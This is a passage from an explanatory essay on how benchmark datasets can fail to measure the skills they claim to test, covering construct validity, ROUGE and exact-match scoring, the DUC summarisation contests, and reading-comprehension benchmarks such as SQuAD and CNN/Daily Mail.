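# How benchmark datasets can fail to measure the capability they claim to test

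## What a benchmark score is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems on a named skill such as reading comprehension. Its creators collect the items and split them into a training set, which developers may use as they like, and a test set for comparing the finished systems. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* traces the practice to the late 1950s and notes that it grew out of common sense, with little theory behind it. Technology executives now tell shareholders their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

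The shareholders take the score as a rough sign of how much the system knows and how well it reasons, and presumably have no interest in the 14,042 questions themselves. That inference fails if a system can reach the right answers without that knowledge or reasoning. The answer may not depend on the question, or the wording may reveal the answer. A document may be so short that picking out the important part takes no effort. Sometimes the recorded answer is wrong, and systems that answer correctly lose points.

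### Two items and their scores

An item is one test case. It consists of an input, usually with a question or query attached, and a reference answer that the scoring program compares with the system's output. The reference answers for a whole test make up its answer key.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used paid online workers to build SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark of 107,785 questions on Wikipedia articles. In one item, the passage explains that precipitation is a product of condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the reference answer is "gravity". SQuAD has two scoring rules, and both ignore punctuation and articles such as "the". One of them, exact match, gives a point only if the system's answer is otherwise identical to a reference answer, so "gravity" gets 1 and "under gravity" gets 0.

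The second rule, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "under gravity", precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67. The two rules also gave different results when Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one human answer to each test question against other people's answers. Humans reached 86.8% on F1 but only 77.0% on exact match. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person answered "monsoon trough" and another answered "movement of the monsoon trough".

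The other item belongs to query-focused summarisation, the task of summarising one or more documents to answer a given query. Nema, Khapra and colleagues collected 12,695 such items from Debatepedia, an online encyclopedia of arguments for and against, in *Diversity driven Attention Model for Query-based Abstractive Summarization* (2017). One query asks whether algae biofuel takes up too much land. According to the document, algae ponds could yield 30 to 100 times as much biodiesel per acre as corn, soy or palm oil, and the most efficient systems, stacked tubes of water called photo-bioreactors, need hardly any land. The reference summary is "Algae photo-bioreactors require very little land".

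A sensible scoring rule can't require a system to produce exactly those six words. Summarisation researchers therefore use ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE appeals to them because it saves labour. Lin notes in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a summarisation contest sponsored by the US standards agency NIST, would take over 3,000 hours of human work. ROUGE-1 is the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the system's summary. ROUGE-2 is the same measure for pairs of adjacent words.

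Suppose a system writes "Algae reactors need very little land". Four of the reference's six words appear (algae, very, little, land), so ROUGE-1 is 4/6, or 0.67. Two of the reference's five adjacent pairs appear, "very little" and "little land", so ROUGE-2 is 0.40. Suppose another system writes "Algae photo-bioreactors seldom require very little land". This sentence reverses the meaning but contains all six reference words and four of the five pairs, so it scores 1.00 and 0.80, well above the correct summary.

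Lin gives a similar example. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. Another variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It gives the two sentences 0.75 and 0.50 respectively, but in the algae example it still scores the false summary higher, by 0.92 to 0.67. Such errors may matter less when scores are averaged over many summaries, but ROUGE measures shared wording, and whether shared wording indicates a good summary depends heavily on the reference.

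### From construct to claim

Psychologists use the term "construct" for a skill or property that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, describes the steps from a construct to a published claim about it. Researchers choose a task that stands in for the construct (the paper's term is "phenomenon"), then the particular items, then a metric to score the outputs, and finally they make the claim. In the paper's example, GSM8K, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school math word problems, the items are the problems that annotators wrote, and the metric is exact match.

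Any link can break. The construct may have no agreed definition, as with "harmlessness". The task may demand skills other than the intended one. GSM8K, for example, requires arithmetic and reading as well as reasoning, so a model that reasons well but multiplies badly will lose points. The metric may reject good answers or reward bad ones, as the monsoon trough and the algae reactors show. This risk is widespread, since 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined use exact match for at least part of their scoring. Finally, the claim may go beyond what the score supports. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious when people read its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) explains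 that people are tempted to make this inference because they understand a word like "reasoning" as they would if it described a person, and so infer a whole set of related abilities.

The failures discussed here are mostly in the items, which can look faultless and still not require the skill being tested. Bean and colleagues mention benchmarks that borrow questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The people who set such an exam choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a good score on it would not predict how well a model handles large ones. This problem comes from how the whole set was put together, and readers cannot detect it from any single question or from a table of scores.

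### Construct validity

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from Cronbach and Meehl (1955). *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Some tests do not need a construct. An employer who gives applicants a block-stacking test may care only whether the score predicts job performance, which the employer can check directly. Construct validity matters when the tester has no such outcome to check the score against and wants to interpret it as a measure of an attribute. The tester then has to work out which constructs account for the differences between test-takers' scores.

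Their example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Using X to predict sweating doesn't require knowing what X measures. But if a psychologist says that X measures proneness to anxiety, more evidence is necessary, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at the news. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, as expected if it measures anxiety. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which is evidence against the ambition explanation. The strong and weak correlations together support the claim that X measures anxiety.

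For a benchmark, construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the construct. There are rival theories of validity, but they share the same basic problem. The concept carries over fairly easily from people to machines because, as Freiesleben points out, psychological tests and benchmarks both consist of items, a rule for marking errors, and an average. Cronbach and Meehl ask whether one test measures reading ability, quantitative reasoning or "response sets", meaning habits of answering that have little to do with the content. The same question applies to a language model's score on a reading test.

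Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, not to the test itself. A high SQuAD score might be good evidence that a system can find a phrase in a Wikipedia paragraph but poor evidence that it understands what it reads. Messick names two main threats to validity. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, the scores depend on something other than the construct. This can lower scores, as when a history exam demands more reading skill than some pupils have. It can also raise them, and Messick's description of this "construct-irrelevant easiness" fits AI benchmarks closely. Clues in the items let some people answer correctly without the skill, or some already know the reading passage.

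Annotation artefacts, the patterns that people or models leave in the items they write, are a clear case of irrelevant easiness. In a summarisation benchmark, documents that are too short are a case of underrepresentation, because part of summarising is deciding what to leave out. The documents that Nema and colleagues collected average 66.4 words and the summaries 11.16, so there are few such decisions to make.

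Queries that make no difference to the summary fall under both headings. The document in the algae item is about acreage throughout, so anyone who summarised it without seeing the query would probably mention land anyway. If most items are like this, the test has left out the "query-focused" part of its construct, and its scores reflect ordinary summarising.

Wrong reference answers mostly create irrelevant difficulty, because a system loses points for being right. They also limit the score a system can earn through the skill being tested. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that is always right scores 90%. A system that scores 95% must have reproduced the key's mistakes on at least 5% of the items, so something other than the skill raised its score.

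Messick warns that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted. Background knowledge raises the same difficulty in a reading test. Arguably, everyone uses what they already know when they read, so an item is not necessarily bad just because a system can answer it without the passage.

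### What one clue does to a score

A small calculation shows how much damage an artefact can do. Take a multiple-choice test with four options per item, and suppose that 40% of the items contain a clue that always points to the right option. A system with no skill at all, which has learned the clue and guesses on the remaining items, scores

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55

or 55%, where blind guessing would give 25%. Anyone who compares that 55% with chance will conclude that the system has acquired a fair amount of the skill.

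The clue also narrows the score gap between systems. If a system can solve a share s of the items by skill and guesses on the rest, it scores 0.25 + 0.75s without the clue. If the clue is no more common on easy items than on hard ones, the system scores 0.40 + 0.60 × (0.25 + 0.75s) = 0.55 + 0.45s with it.

| Items the system can solve by skill | Score without the clue | Score with the clue |
|---|---|---|
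| None | 25% | 55% |
| 20% | 40% | 64% |
| 80% | 85% | 91% |

The weak system in the second row trails the strong one in the third by 45 points on a clean test and by 27 points on the flawed one. The clue appears in 40% of the items and reduces the gap by 40%. The flawed test still ranks the systems correctly, even though its absolute scores are wrong. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems defends benchmarks on similar grounds. It argues that they are reliable for ranking models, because in image recognition, accuracy figures changed from one dataset to the next while the ranking stayed much the same.

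But that holds only because every system in the table uses the clue to the full. A system that ignores the clue must solve 40% of the items by skill, and guess on the rest, to tie with a system that has no skill but knows the clue, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 is also 0.55. If it can solve only 30%, it scores 47.5% and ranks below the system with no skill. The ranking therefore depends as much on which systems learned the clue, and how they learned it, as on how many items contain it.

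### Fine-tuned and prompted models

A system can learn a clue most directly from the benchmark's own training items. Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on those items, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the reference answers. The training and test items normally have the same origin. For SQuAD, the researchers first divided the articles at random into training, development and test sets. The same pool of workers then wrote up to five questions per paragraph for all three, at a recommended four minutes a paragraph. Any habit the workers had is therefore likely to appear in all three sets. Fine-tuning reinforces whatever predicts the reference answer, whether that is a worker's habit or the skill being tested.

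A prompted model gets no such training. It receives an instruction, perhaps with some solved examples, and answers with its weights unchanged. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made this way of testing prominent in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They distinguished zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, from one-shot prompts, which add a single example, and few-shot prompts, which typically add 10 to 100. One of their reasons for prompting was that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow set of items can exploit accidental patterns in them, so even a human-level score may exaggerate its real ability. They wrote that zero-shot prompting avoids this unless the patterns are very common in the text on which the model first trained. A habit that test writers share everywhere, such as making the correct option the longest, might be common enough,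 though a quirk of one group of workers probably would not be.

The line between the two kinds of model has since blurred, because a model that nobody has fine-tuned on a benchmark may still have trained extensively on similar material. Developers now train on huge, lightly filtered collections of web text, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it resembled a given test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a growing set of practices in which developers use their knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. They show that these practices distort comparisons between models, though they do not regard them as cheating and distinguish them from the leakage of actual test items.

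The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems recommends fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before the test, so that all of them are equally prepared. This makes sense for ranking models, but if the data come from the benchmark's own training set, it also teaches every model the clues. The weak and strong systems from the table would rank in the right order, at 64% and 91%, even though the weak system can solve only one item in five.

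## 2005 to 2016: query-focused summarisation tests that did not need the query

From 2005 to 2007, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC) ran the first large contest in query-focused summarisation. It gave each system a query and a cluster of news articles, and asked for a summary of at most 250 words that answered the query. Researchers soon noticed that systems which ignored the query scored about as well as many that used it. The contest had only 50 items, and its weakness lay in the documents rather than in clues that a model could learn from training items, as in later benchmarks for fine-tuned models.

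### How NIST built the clusters

One query from 2005 was about what American tobacco companies did to expand overseas in the early 1990s, where they did it, and how their parent companies fared. NIST wanted questions like this, which a single name, date or quantity could not answer. Each of the 50 queries that year came with 25 to 50 articles from the Los Angeles Times and the Financial Times. The 2006 contest had 50 queries and the 2007 contest had 45, with 25 articles per query.

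Dang's *Overview of DUC 2005* reports that people needed about five hours to write one reference summary. NIST hoped that a shared query would make different people's summaries of the same cluster of documents more alike. Most of the 31 competing teams built systems that ranked sentences by relevance to the query and then removed repetition.

NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* describes how assessors were to build the clusters. An assessor started from a subject that already had at least 35 relevant articles from TREC, an older NIST series on document retrieval. The assessor read the articles, looked for an interesting aspect, wrote a query about it, and chose 25 to 50 articles relevant to that query. A person had therefore done much of the selecting before a system received the cluster. Because the assessor wrote the query after reading the articles, they would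 also tend to ask about what was in them.

### Summarisers that never saw the query

Earlier work had found that generic summarisers, which take no query, performed very similarly to query-focused ones even when the task was to answer a query. Gupta, Nenkova and Jurafsky (2007) tried to find out why in *Measuring Importance and Query Relevance in Topic-focused Multi-document Summarization*. They built simple summarisers that scored each sentence by adding up the importance of its words. One measured a word's importance by its frequency in the document cluster. Another used a statistical test to find words that were much more common in the cluster than in the other DUC clusters, and counted those words equally. Each summariser ran on the DUC 2005 data twice, once on all the sentences and once on only those that shared a word with the query.

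The team scored the results with ROUGE-SU4, a variant that counts single words plus pairs of words that occur in the same order with at most four others between them. Restricting the frequency summariser to query-related sentences lowered its score from 0.120 to 0.118. The same restriction raised the statistical summariser's score from 0.119 to 0.122, and to 0.125 when it also treated the query's words as important. These differences are small, since each score had a 95% confidence interval of roughly plus or minus 0.007.

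Gupta and colleagues considered two opposite explanations. Either too few sentences matched the query to give the summariser enough text, or so many matched that the restriction removed almost nothing important. To find out, they expanded each query with every content word from the human summaries of its cluster, which no real system could do. Scores rose by only about 0.002. Relevant sentences were plentiful, if sharing one word with the query counts as relevance. On average, 57% of the sentences in a cluster met that test for the original query, and 86% met it for the expanded one.

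One of their examples shows how a summariser can follow a query without being given it. The query asks about organised crime that crosses borders or involves more than one country. The statistical test ranks "crime", "country" and "border" among the top words in that cluster, so a generic summariser already favours sentences containing them.

Gupta and colleagues suspected that this was an accident and that the assessors had shaped their queries around the articles, which is plausible given NIST's procedure. They suggested that future contests include a strong generic summariser as a baseline and mix some irrelevant articles into the clusters.

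NIST had tried the first idea before their paper appeared. Dang (2007), a set of slides in *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007*, reports the results. NIST entered CLASSY04, the top generic summariser of the 2004 contest, without giving it the queries. Assessors rated every summary from 1 to 5 on how much it helped to answer the query, and CLASSY04 came 17th of 32 with an average of 2.71. Of the 30 competing entries, 14 did worse. But the two best entries, at 3.40 and 3.31, were significantly better than CLASSY04, and Dang concluded that "Topic focus matters".

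That conclusion is fair for the top-ranked systems, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the query. The competing systems differed from CLASSY04 in many other ways, and a well-built generic system might beat a poorly built query-focused one on any test.

A rival explanation is that the systems used queries badly, which would make them tie with systems that had no query, however good the test was. Dang (2006), in *DUC 2005*, had argued that even the best systems had trouble finding sentences relevant to the question rather than merely representative of the articles. Only eight did significantly better on responsiveness than a baseline that copied the first 250 words of the most recent article.

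### Changing the selection and keeping the summariser

Baumel, Cohen and Elhadad (2016), in *Topic Concentration in Query Focused Summarization Datasets*, designed an experiment that bears on this disagreement. They were interested in topic concentration, the share of the input text that is already relevant to the query. If it is very high, a system gains nothing by selecting relevant text, because almost any text will do. Their test works as follows:

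1. Rank the passages in a cluster by relevance to the query.
2. Keep the top 750 words and discard the rest.
3. Run a generic summariser on what remains, and score its summary with ROUGE.
4. Repeat with the top 1,000 words, then 1,250, and so on up to 2,250.

The summariser in step 3 is always KLSum, which picks sentences so that the words of the summary occur in nearly the same proportions as the words of the input. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

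KL = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

Here P(w) is the share of word w in the input, Q(w) is its share in the summary, and the sum runs over all the words. If an input consists only of the words "drug", "police" and "court", in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, a summary with the same shares has a divergence of 0. A summary with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% has a divergence of 0.23 (using natural logarithms), so KLSum would choose the first.

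KLSum does not take the query as input, so the query can affect the summary only by determining which passages survive step 2. If the surviving passages contain words in much the same proportions as the rest of the cluster, KLSum will produce much the same summary with or without the filter.

The researchers ranked the passages in three ways. Two were ordinary retrieval methods that compare the words of a passage with those of the query. The third, which they called the gold model, ranked passages by how closely their vocabulary matched the human reference summaries. A real system could not do this, but they included it to show what near-perfect retrieval would achieve. It also partly addresses Dang's explanation, since a system using the gold model is unlikely to miss relevant text.

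If selecting relevant text matters, the score should rise as the ranking improves and fall as less relevant text is added. On DUC 2005 the scores stayed flat. KLSum did as well with 750 words as with 2,250, out of about 12,000 in a cluster. The same was true of DUC 2006 and 2007. Baumel and colleagues concluded that DUC 2005 "behaves as if all sentences were relevant".

### Several queries for one cluster

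To check that the test could give a different answer, they built a dataset with lower concentration, called Topically Diverse QFS or TD-QFS. It has four clusters of consumer health articles, on asthma, lung cancer, obesity and Alzheimer's disease. Each cluster has 125 to 289 documents and 8 to 12 queries from the search logs of PubMed, a medical literature database. Baumel (2016), in *Topically Diverse Query Focus Summarization (TD-QFS)*, gives the Alzheimer's cluster as an example. All its documents concern the disease, but some are about symptoms and others about cognitive impairment or semantic dementia. A summary of the whole cluster would be a poor answer to a query about any one of these topics.

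The curves now fell sharply as less relevant text was added. Biased-LexRank, a strong query-focused system that had barely beaten generic ones on DUC 2005, clearly beat them on TD-QFS. ROUGE-SU4 scores ranged from 0.155 to 0.351, compared with 0.119 to 0.136 on DUC 2005.

The top of the TD-QFS range should be given less weight because the gold model selects passages that resemble the reference summaries, and ROUGE then measures resemblance to those same summaries. Methods that used only the query scored lower. The team's best was a very simple method that ran KLSum on the five documents most similar to the query, and it still scored well below the gold model.

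Baumel and colleagues also applied the word-overlap measure of Gupta and colleagues to TD-QFS, and argued that it fails because it finds high concentration there too. The figures support this for only one version of the measure:

| Sentences sharing a word with | DUC 2005, average (range) | TD-QFS, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| The original query | 57% (13–82%) | 28.5% (1.4–57%) |
| The query plus all content words from the human summaries | 86% (52–98%) | 83.7% (67.8–92%) |

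With the expanded query, the two datasets look almost identical because a word like "asthma" appears in nearly every human summary of the asthma cluster and in a large share of its sentences. One shared word is enough for a match, so a sentence about inhalers counts as relevant to a query about causes.

The original queries do separate the datasets, but this may be partly because they differ in length. TD-QFS queries average about three words. DUC 2005 queries average 26.6, according to *Improve Query Focused Abstractive Summarization by Incorporating Answer Relevance* (2021). A longer query has more chances to match. Neither version of the measure is much use for comparing datasets, so it was reasonable to look for another.

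### What else could make the curve flat

The flat curve is good evidence that DUC did little to test selection, but weaker evidence that nearly all the text was relevant. The largest selection, 2,250 words, is about 19% of a 12,000-word cluster, or only 11% of a cluster if the 2021 paper's average of about 20,000 words for DUC 2005 is right. If a quarter of the text in a cluster were relevant and the ranking were perfect, every selection from 750 to 2,250 words would contain only relevant text, and the curve would be flat. So a flat curve cannot show whether 25% or 90% of the text was relevant. The comparison with KLSum on the whole, unfiltered cluster is more informative on this point because it includes the other 80 to 90% of the text.

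The results ranged from 0.119 to 0.136, and a difference of this size could have moved a system from tenth place to first in DUC 2005. In the official results, the best system scored 0.132 on ROUGE-SU4 and the tenth-best scored 0.119. The comparison is rough because NIST averaged over the reference summaries slightly differently. An experiment with 50 queries and confidence intervals as wide as those of Gupta and colleagues can easily miss an effect this large.

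ROUGE is a crude metric, and an insensitive metric could flatten any curve, but insensitivity alone is unlikely to explain the contrast between the datasets. Dang found that the ranking of systems by ROUGE-SU4 in 2005 correlated at 0.87 with their ranking by human judges of responsiveness. The human summaries all scored between 0.151 and 0.178, above the best system. The same metric also produced steep curves on TD-QFS. It might still not register a modest improvement in focus.

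The summariser is a more serious worry. Two of the three researchers behind TD-QFS later supplied evidence on this. In *Query Focused Abstractive Summarization*, Baumel, Eyal and Elhadad (2018) took a neural network trained to summarise single news articles and applied it to the longest article in each DUC cluster. On DUC 2006 it scored 0.148 on ROUGE-1 without the query. First removing the half of the sentences less relevant to the query made almost no difference (0.147). But when they left the article whole and used relevance to adjust how much attention the network gave each word, the score rose to 0.163. The gain was larger on DUC 2007 and smaller on DUC 2005.

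The 2016 experiment used the query only for filtering, and here filtering did not help on data where the query did. In a second experiment, on whole clusters, the 2018 team replaced relevance to the query with similarity to the reference summaries. This raised ROUGE-SU4 on DUC 2005 from 0.157 to 0.179. Part of that gain must come from leaking the reference's wording, but KLSum's scores barely changed in 2016 despite the same leak. KLSum and the filter, rather than DUC, therefore probably explain some of the flatness in the 2016 results.

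*Query-Focused Summaries or Query-Biased Summaries?* (Katragadda and Varma, 2009) offers further evidence that the query had some influence. In DUC 2007, only 35.6% of the input sentences contained a query word, compared with the 57% that Gupta and colleagues found for 2005. Such sentences made up 58% of the human summaries and about 77% of the sentences that the systems picked. Systems that relied more on query words tended to score higher on ROUGE-2, with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.73 when the researchers also accounted for the number of query words in each sentence.

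This doesn't prove that query words caused the higher scores, since the better teams may also have done other things well. If the assessors took their queries from the main themes of the articles, favouring query words would also have helped systems find central sentences. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the query was irrelevant.

The comparison with TD-QFS is also uncontrolled, because TD-QFS differs from DUC in subject matter, query length and the length of its reference summaries, which average about 117 words where DUC allowed 250. Adding irrelevant articles to DUC clusters, as Gupta and colleagues suggested, would have been a cleaner experiment because the queries and reference summaries could have stayed the same. A more direct test, which neither team ran, would compare the existing references with summaries that people wrote of the same DUC clusters without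 seeing the queries.

On balance, the query helped somewhat in DUC, and the best systems of 2007 used it. But a good generic summariser could rank in the middle without using the query. A middling DUC score was therefore no evidence that a system could focus on a question, the skill the task was named after.

### DUC after the criticism

In 2008 DUC became the summarisation track of another conference, TAC, with different tasks (*Automatic text summarization*, 2019), but researchers kept using the DUC data. The 2018 team tested their neural summariser on DUC 2005 to 2007, two years after two of them had helped to show what was wrong with those datasets. The 2021 paper on answer relevance used the same three sets. *QuOTeS* (2023) describes TD-QFS and the case against the older data, but in the same passage calls the DUC sets the reference benchmark in the field.

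TD-QFS did not replace the DUC datasets, and its size may be one reason. By the late 2010s researchers wanted data to train neural networks. *Query Focused Multi-Document Summarization with Distant Supervision* (Xu and Lapata, 2020) says that existing systems still relied on retrieval methods because they lacked training data. TD-QFS, with four clusters and 40 queries, could not supply enough of it, and neither could DUC. Nema and colleagues had tried to provide training data with Debatepedia, but its documents are far shorter than a DUC cluster.

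## 2015 to 2020: reading comprehension questions that needed little reading

Researchers in reading comprehension had the same shortage of training data until 2015, when a team at DeepMind found a way to generate questions automatically from news articles. CNN and the Daily Mail summarized their articles in a few bullet points. The team's program deleted one name from a bullet point, and the system being tested had to recover it from the article. This produced more than a million questions. Other teams copied the method or went back to paying people to write questions. Over the next five years, researchers found that systems could score well on many of these benchmarks with much less reading than the creators had intended. Those systems are now obsolete, and their scores matter here only as evidence about the questions.

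### Names deleted from news summaries

A system might fill such a gap using general knowledge about people in the news. To prevent this, the DeepMind team replaced every name with a numbered marker, so that one person might be "Entity 23" throughout an item. Articles mention 26 entities on average, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time.

In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) sorted 100 of the CNN questions by what a reader would need in order to answer them. In the easiest kind, the words next to the gap in the question also appear next to the answer in the article. In one example, an expert thinks that Entity 0 "is leaning toward" the missing person, and the article contains the same words followed by Entity 60. Other questions require the reader to recognise a paraphrase. In one of these, the missing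 person understands why Entity 0 won't play at his tournament, and the article quotes Entity 3 as saying that Entity 0 had called to tell him so.

Chen and colleagues also built two systems, a simple classifier and a neural network, and counted how many items of each kind they answered correctly:

| What the item requires | Items | Classifier correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the exact words around the gap | 13 | 13 | 13 |
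| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Using partial clues, such as a shared word | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing would help: preprocessing broke the item | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

The software that assigned the markers caused the errors in the eight broken items. It had to match names and phrases that referred to the same person or organisation, and in one item it gave a single organisation two different numbers. The researchers doubted that a person could confidently answer the 17 items in the next row.

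The classifier used eight kinds of hand-designed clue, such as how often an entity occurs in the article and whether the words beside it match the words beside the gap. It scored 67.9% on the CNN test set, compared with 63.8% for DeepMind's best neural network and 66.8% for the best single system since then. Removing the word-matching clue lowered its score the most, from 67.1% to 60.5% on the development set. The team's neural network scored 73.6%, and they concluded that there was hardly any room left for improvement, because about a quarter of the items had no clear answer.

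That quarter is a rough estimate. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, and the estimate depends on what three researchers considered too hard. The finding that very few items needed more than one sentence is more certain. Still, 41 items required recognising a paraphrase, which is surely part of reading. The benchmark tested a narrow piece of reading comprehension and included many faulty items, which is a milder failure than testing something else entirely. Researchers later reused the same articles and bullet points as a summarisation benchmark.

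### Removing the question or the passage

An audit like this relies on people's judgement of what an item requires. A partial-input baseline avoids that by measuring how well a system scores when given only part of each item, such as the question without the passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) complained that the creators of reading benchmarks seldom reported such baselines, and ran them on five benchmarks and a variant of one.

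They corrupted the data and left the systems unchanged. For the passage-only version, they paired each passage and its correct answer with a random question. For the question-only version, they kept the question and randomised the passage. Where a system had to pick its answer out of the passage, they scattered the possible answers among random words so that it could still select one.

One of the benchmarks was bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks that each target one type of reasoning, with questions made from templates and a vocabulary of about 150 words. Models given only the passage, without the question, scored 50% or more on 14 of the 20 tasks. Guessing is enough to score 50% on the tasks with yes-or-no questions. But on one task, models scored 60% with only the passage and 39% with the full input, and on another they scored 100% with either. On a third task, they scored 91% with only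 the question and 93% with the full input.

The Children's Book Test uses 20 consecutive sentences from a story as the passage. The question is the 21st sentence with a word missing, and the system chooses among ten words of the same part of speech. Who-did-What resembles the CNN task, but the gap is in the opening sentence of one news article, the passage is another article about the same events, and the names are left in. Some of the results were:

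| Benchmark | System | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Memory network | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Children's Book Test, names | Memory network | 35.0% | 29.1% | 24.1% |
| Children's Book Test, names | Gated-attention reader | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What | Gated-attention reader | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
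| CNN | Gated-attention reader | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The memory network did slightly better on verbs and prepositions without the story. This is not very surprising, since the rest of a sentence often determines which preposition fits. On Who-did-What, Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the system had memorised facts about particular people. If so, that would justify DeepMind's decision to hide the names in the CNN task.

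In the two rows for names, the memory network lost 5.9 points without the story, while the gated-attention reader lost 24.3 on the same items. The memory network's small loss therefore shows mainly that it made poor use of the story. A better system might have found something useful there for the verbs too, but Kaushik and Lipton tried only the memory network on verbs and prepositions.

Their test of passage length has the same weakness. They gave a version of the memory network only the last of the 20 sentences. Its accuracy hardly changed for names (22.6% to 22.8%), rose for prepositions (34.1% to 37.9%) and fell a little for verbs (48.8% to 45.0%). They concluded that a system needs only the last sentence for comparable accuracy. But accuracy on common nouns fell by about a fifth, from 31.6% to 24.8%. The memory network also recovered only 22.6% of the names from the whole story, while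 another system recovered 74.9%, so its results are a poor guide to what the first 19 sentences contribute.

Kaushik and Lipton praised SQuAD as unusually well designed because models given only the question or only the passage scored so low on it. SQuAD's format guarantees some of those low scores. Most paragraphs have several questions, and a system that never sees the question has to give the same answer to all of them. If five questions have five different answers, it can get only one right. A system that must copy its answer from the passage has just as little basis for choosing one when the passage is gibberish.

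The method became established anyway. Other researchers found in the same year that systems could classify pairs of sentences after seeing only one of the two, and researchers later argued at length over what such results prove. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that anyone who publishes a reading benchmark, or a new system for one, report question-only and passage-only scores. They worried that this would go against researchers' interests, since a dataset paper may be easier to publish without unflattering baselines.

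### A distracting sentence

Low partial-input scores rule out shortcuts that use only the question or only the passage. A system can still take a shortcut that uses both, by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and copying a phrase of the right type from it. Jia and Liang (2017) had already shown in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that SQuAD systems were vulnerable to this. They ended each passage with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

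One question in Jia and Liang's paper is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program first changed key words in the question, turning "ABC" into "NBC" and "domestic" into "foreign", so that the new sentence could not contradict the real answer. It then picked a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to make the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five paid workers each wrote a version with corrected grammar, and three others removed any version that was ungrammatical or answered the original question. Finally, the researchers tried the remaining versions on the system being tested and kept the one that hurt its performance most.

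The average F1 of 16 published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on 1,000 questions. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from the last step of the design, which has several groups of people answer slightly different versions of an item and counts only the worst result, so ordinary slips accumulate. When Jia and Liang instead added one of the approved sentences at random, human F1 fell by only 3.4 points, while the systems' average still fell by about 29.

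The four systems studied most closely took their wrong answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of their failures. They were also more likely to answer correctly despite that sentence when the question repeated a phrase from the passage word for word. Both findings suggest that the systems were matching words. The failures also expose a flaw in the benchmark, because the systems had averaged 75.4 on SQuAD without being able to tell a sentence that answers a question from one that merely resembles it. The systems themselves might be excused, because they had never met such sentences in training, and people also do badly on unfamiliar tests.

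Training on altered passages raised one system's score on the altered test from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang then moved the extra sentence to the start of the passage and used a different set of fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the old fake answers.

### Two-step questions with one-step answers

One response was to write questions that a system could not answer from a single paragraph. Researchers call these questions "multi-hop", where each hop is a step from one fact to the next. HotpotQA, released in 2018, has about 113,000 questions that paid workers wrote so that answering each would require two Wikipedia paragraphs. In its standard form, a system receives those two paragraphs and eight others, called distractors, which a search program chose because their wording resembles the question's.

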